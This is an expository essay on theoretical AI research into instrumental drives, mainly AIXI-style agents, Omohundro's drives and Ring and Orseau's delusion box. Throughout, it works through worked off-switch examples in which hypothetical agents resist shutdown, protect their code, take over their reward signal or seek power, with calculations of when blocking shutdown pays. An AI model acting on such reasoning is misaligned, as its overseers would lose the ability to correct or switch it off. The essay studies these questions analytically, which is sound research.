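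*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces each drive to a single conditional. For self-protection, the premises are that a robot wants to play chess well and that switching it off would stop it from playing. The second premise is a fact about the world, and it affects the robot's behavior only if the robot believes it. The robot must also believe that resisting might work. The other drives have similar premises, for example that more resources would improve the robot's chess.

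Omohundro allowed for exceptions, but they mostly involve unusual goals, such as turning oneself off. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes three cases in which an agent might change its own goals, all of which arise because the agent has to store its goals physically. For example, an agent might delete part of a very long description of its goals to save space.

The talk also relies on a theorem from economics that others can exploit an agent unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility under "some subjective probability distribution". For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste money. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove all such weaknesses. But the theorem doesn't determine which probability distribution to use. AIXI with a dogmatic prior already maximises expected utility and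 updates by Bayes' rule, so removing irrationalities would not change that prior.

### From most goals to universal agents

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general claim its usual name, instrumental convergence. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* describes it as the thesis that a wide range of ends have common means, including self-preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources. Bostrom thinks we should be humble about what a superintelligent agent will want, but not about the means it will use. His view assumes that the agent can tell which means work.

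*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) applied similar reasoning to agents modeled on AIXI. The paper described a hypothetical "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its percepts before it receives them. An agent that maximises reward would set the box to give reward 1 at every step and stop pursuing its task.

They also calculated how confident the agent must be. Let p be its probability that the box exists and r̄ the reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), even if the agent would get the maximum reward in every world without a box. So it will use the box once

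$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects 0.5 without the box needs to be 67 percent sure that the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 needs to be 91 percent sure. Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent had already explored enough to be that confident.

Next they let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, the only alternative to the original code is a "simpleton" program that sets the box to give 0. The agent then gets reward 1 exactly when its code is intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only goal is to survive. A knowledge-seeking agent also tries to avoid such changes, but it won't use the box, because fake percepts would teach it nothing about the world.

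The survival result applies to an agent that knows its environment completely. Ring and Orseau thought it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would behave similarly, and identically in the limit. But Orseau had proved a year earlier that AIXI can permanently underperform an agent that knows its environment.

| Source | Predicted behavior | What the agent must believe |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | It resists shutdown | Shutdown would end its games, and resisting might prevent that |
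| Gallow, on Bostrom's thesis | It preserves itself and acquires resources | These means really do serve its ends |
| Ring and Orseau, on the delusion box | It takes over its reward signal | It can probably control that signal |
| Ring and Orseau, on survival | It protects its code | The whole truth about its environment |

### Two agents and an off switch

A numerical example shows how much an agent's choice depends on these beliefs. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.95 earns 0.6 per step for some task. Its operators occasionally ask it to switch off, with requests at least 100 steps apart. If it complies, it earns nothing for five steps and then goes back to work. If it blocks the switch, it keeps working without penalty. At the moment of a request, a policy of complying has a value of about 0.46 and a policy of blocking 0.60, so an agent that knew all this would block the switch every time.

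Two AIXIs with dogmatic priors can respond to the switch in opposite ways. Suppose the first prior prescribes "do the task, and comply when asked", and the second prescribes "do the task, and block the switch when asked". With ε = 0.01, the first agent is 99 percent sure that blocking leads to hell, so it values blocking at no more than 0.0099 and complies. The second agent is equally sure that complying leads to hell, so it blocks the switch.

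The theorem on dogmatic priors requires a policy to have an expected value above ε. Both policies easily meet this condition once the agent has learned what to expect, and with a smaller ε they also meet it in the early steps.

The two agents have the same task and rewards, and both priors are universal. Each agent has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score under its own prior, and neither ever sees evidence against its dogma. Changing the facts does not change what either agent does. Suppose the operators use the five steps for maintenance, after which the agent earns 0.9 per step until the next request. Complying is now worth about 0.70, but the second agent still blocks the switch.

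With a small enough ε, the first agent would accept even a permanent shutdown. The condition depends on what the agent expects, and before the shutdown the ordinary mixture always assigns some probability to rewards after it. For any fixed period, such as the first million steps, some ε makes the agent comply with a request made at any point in that period.

A third prior could deter the agent from using the delusion box. With ε = 0.01, the agent would value using the box at no more than 0.0099, so it would avoid the box as long as it expected more than 0.01 from its ordinary work.

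Leike and Hutter's theorem is about policies in general and doesn't mention drives. But one can infer from it that maximising reward under a universal prior does not entail self-preservation, taking over the reward signal or any similar drive. It doesn't follow that AIXI would lack these drives on an ordinary reference machine, or on most machines.

### What accurate beliefs would restore

Omohundro's premises are true of the real world. An unplugged robot wins no games, and a capable agent could learn this without being unplugged, by watching what happens to other robots or working it out from physics. Simple laws cover both the actions an agent has taken and those it hasn't, whereas a dogma adds an exception for one kind of action. Such exceptions seem to get a high weight only on universal machines designed to give them one, though nobody has proved this for ordinary programming languages.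 Omohundro could also say that a prior that predicts punishment for resistance explicitly counteracts the drive.

An agent with badly wrong beliefs might not survive long anyway. Hibbard points out in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures than reward tampering. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself trying to dry his hair.

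This reply is strong, and it probably applies to most agents that anyone would build on purpose. But an agent can be very competent and still be wrong about resisting shutdown. The policy in a dogmatic prior could be "play excellent chess, and comply when asked". AIXI would then play excellent chess and correctly predict the value of its own policy, but still be wrong about what would happen if it blocked the off switch.

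How accurate the agent's beliefs must be for it to resist shutdown depends on whether the shutdown is permanent. In the shutdown example without maintenance, suppose the agent thinks blocking works with probability p and otherwise leads to hell. Blocking is worth 0.6p and complying 0.46, so the agent blocks only if p is above about 0.77. If shutdown is permanent and the agent is sure it will get nothing afterwards, it will block if it sees any chance of success. Resistance is therefore a much more robust prediction for permanent shutdown, provided the agent correctly understands what shutdown means. In the version with maintenance, a fully informed agent would comply.

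Hutter still predicts such drives in later papers. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, write that taking over the reward signal is the correct behavior for a reward maximiser. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write that AIXI would "arguably" seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. Both statements are compatible with the 2015 theorem if they apply to agents whose beliefs are roughly right.

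The 2020 paper also describes a reward maximiser designed not to seek power. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and it maximises only the rewards in the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and the agent gets reward 0 for the remaining steps. In an episode of 100 steps, persuading the operator to leave after step 40 would forfeit the rewards of the last 60. Any influence over the outside world would come too late to raise the current episode's reward.

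The agent's beliefs matter even here. Cohen and colleagues note a gap in this informal argument and choose the agent's world-models and prior to address it. They argue that, with a further assumption, BoMAI will probably become indifferent to outside power in the limit.

### Becoming accurate by exploring

An agent could also get accurate beliefs by trying everything, but if it is guaranteed to learn this way, it can't avoid a lasting danger forever, as the theorem on curiosity and destruction showed. Outside heaven, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent that keeps getting shutdown requests will comply with infinitely many of them and block infinitely many others. Such an agent doesn't reliably protect itself, although it meets the accurate-beliefs condition better than AIXI does.

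The opposite problem affects an agent that cares only about survival. Ring and Orseau imagined an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever it takes action 0, then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes action 0 again. Its drive to survive therefore keeps it from learning which actions are dangerous, and it won't find out if action 0 later becomes safe.

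Exploring enough to guarantee accuracy conflicts with self-protection. An agent could avoid this conflict by watching others or learning from a mentor, but its accuracy would then depend on what they show it.

### Unusual beliefs or unusual goals?

The agent that complies also has another description, because expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. We can try this with Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI, which can maximise any continuous utility function of its whole history instead of the sum of rewards.

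Suppose agent X is 99 percent sure that blocking the switch leads to hell. It values complying at 0.46 and blocking at 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006. Agent Y is only 50 percent sure, but it multiplies every reward after its first act of blocking by 0.02. It also values complying at 0.46 and blocking at 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.006.

No behavioral test could distinguish these two agents. Suppose someone forces each to block the switch once and no hell follows. Both agents then rule out hell. Agent X tries to earn as much reward as it can, and Agent Y makes the same choices because it counts all later rewards at the same 2 percent.

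Defenders of drives can describe a dogmatic AIXI as an agent with ordinary beliefs and a strange goal. This helps them to some extent, because Omohundro already made exceptions for strange goals. But they then need a reason to think such goals are rare, and any way of counting goals involves a choice much like the choice of a prior.

### Drives across random goals

Later formal work makes this choice explicit by drawing the agent's goals at random. Suppose switching off leads to one outcome and staying on lets the agent choose among three. If each outcome gets a random utility from the same distribution, each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so 75 percent of agents prefer to stay on. If staying on offers 99 outcomes, 99 percent do. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in finite Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, keeping more options open is optimal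 for most reward functions.

Gallow studies a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are unknown. Gallow finds that even if Sia's desires are selected at random, rational choice is biased towards options that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires. Such biases make a drive more likely, but not universal. Christian Tarsney concluded in 2025 that the claim that power serves most goals has some truth, but may predict little about an agent without some knowledge of its goals.

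In the example with four outcomes, every agent knows where each choice leads. If they all believed that resisting shutdown led to a single dead end, they would be choosing between two outcomes, and only half would resist. Turner varies the goals in a fixed environment, while Leike and Hutter vary the prior and keep the rewards fixed. Measuring how common a drive is among all possible agents would require a joint distribution over goals and priors. Nobody has found a natural distribution over priors, for the same reasons that nobody has found a natural reference machine.

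### What AIXI believes about death

An agent's attitude to permanent shutdown depends on the reward it expects afterwards. Some of the environments AIXI considers may stop producing percepts, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Researchers often interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. AIXI's value formula counts rewards only until the percepts stop, which is equivalent to a reward of 0 from then on.

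Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with a "perilous" environment. Action 1 always gives reward 1. Action 2 gives reward 2, but each time there is a 50 percent chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for successive steps, always taking action 1 has a value of 1 and always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1.

They also suggest interpreting the missing probability as meaning only that a hypothesis makes no further predictions. The agent then doesn't know what comes next, and they consider a rule under which it assumes the worst continuation. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so an agent that takes action 2 expects at least 1 at every step, plus an extra 1 for as long as the interaction is certain to continue. Their formula gives 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, and the agent now prefers the risky action.

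If 0 is among the possible rewards and none is negative, both readings give the same values, so the choice between them doesn't affect AIXI in its usual form. But the zero point of the reward scale does matter. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter, who found that agents with negative rewards can be suicidal. In the shutdown example, subtracting 1 from every reward turns 0.6 per step into −0.4. Death still counts as 0, so it is now better than working. If the agent couldn't die, the subtraction wouldn't change which actions it prefers.

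In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, Wyeth adds that nobody has sufficiently justified interpreting the missing probability as death. The missing probability comes from programs that stop producing output, and the reference machine determines how much weight those programs get. If AIXI has no experience of shutdown, its estimate of its chance of dying may have little to do with real off switches.

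### An agent inside its world

AIXI also has no concept of itself as a physical object. It interacts with the world from outside, sending actions and receiving percepts, like a person playing a video game. In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, Paul Christiano asked what an approximate AIXI would believe if it ran on a real computer in an indestructible box, with one wire for input and one for output.

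Two models would fit everything the agent observed. In the first, the agent's actions determine the signal on the output wire. In the second, the laws of physics, which also govern the computer, determine the signal, and the agent's actions have no separate effect. Christiano estimated that the second model is about 10,000 bits shorter, so its weight would be larger by a factor of 2^10,000.

An agent that believed the second model would think its actions made no difference and were all equally good, so its choice would depend on less likely models. One of Christiano's examples is a model in which the agent's output has no effect unless it sends a particular 19-bit string, which brings a large reward. Describing this exception takes far fewer than 10,000 bits. The agent might try that string, then another, and behave erratically, neither protecting itself nor accepting shutdown. If it somehow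 believed the first model, it would see no connection between its computer and its ability to act, and might take the computer apart for materials.

Readers disagreed about how likely this is. One argued that every model that rewards a string has an equally complex counterpart that penalises it, so the strange models should cancel out. Christiano considered exact cancellation extremely unlikely. It would require a reference machine that gave both models the same length. A later commenter objected that AIXI's programs receive the agent's actions as free input, so the argument applies mainly to other versions of AIXI or to cases where something interferes with the actions. But a program that describes the physical world still has to specify where the actions enter that world.

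In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied joint AIXI, a version of AIXI that is closer to being part of its world. Joint AIXI predicts its actions and percepts as a single sequence, so it treats its own next action as evidence about which world it is in.

An agent that treats its own actions as evidence can reverse a prediction about shutdown. Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses. In the first, machines like this agent block the switch 90 percent of the time, and blocking sends them to hell, where they earn nothing. In the second, they block it 10 percent of the time, and blocking lets them go on earning 0.6 per step. A shutdown lasts 21 steps, so complying is worth about 0.20 under both hypotheses. Ordinary AIXI values blocking at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so it blocks. Joint AIXI treats blocking as evidence for the first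 hypothesis, which raises that hypothesis's probability to 90 percent. It therefore values blocking at only 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 and complies.

Wyeth and Hutter also proved that joint AIXI can fail to learn even a very simple environment in which each percept repeats the agent's last action. The failure requires a specially chosen, uncomputable sequence of actions. If the agent redistributes the missing probability among the possible next symbols, it learns to predict every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful actions, so how well it would behave in reasonable environments remains an open question.

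Self-improvement is even harder to study with these models. AIXI has unlimited computing power and already plans perfectly, so it has no reason to look for better algorithms. Reflective AIXI, a version Wyeth and Hutter think highly of, can reason about agents as powerful as itself. But it also has unlimited computing power, and they say it is unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement.

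### Trained systems

Wyeth and Hutter note that developers train frontier AI systems mainly to predict the next token of text, and that reinforcement learning also plays an important role. Developers don't build today's systems by choosing a universal prior and computing the best policy. Training doesn't guarantee that a system will maximise reward, or that it will have accurate beliefs about actions it has never tried. People therefore have to test a particular system to find out whether it resists shutdown.
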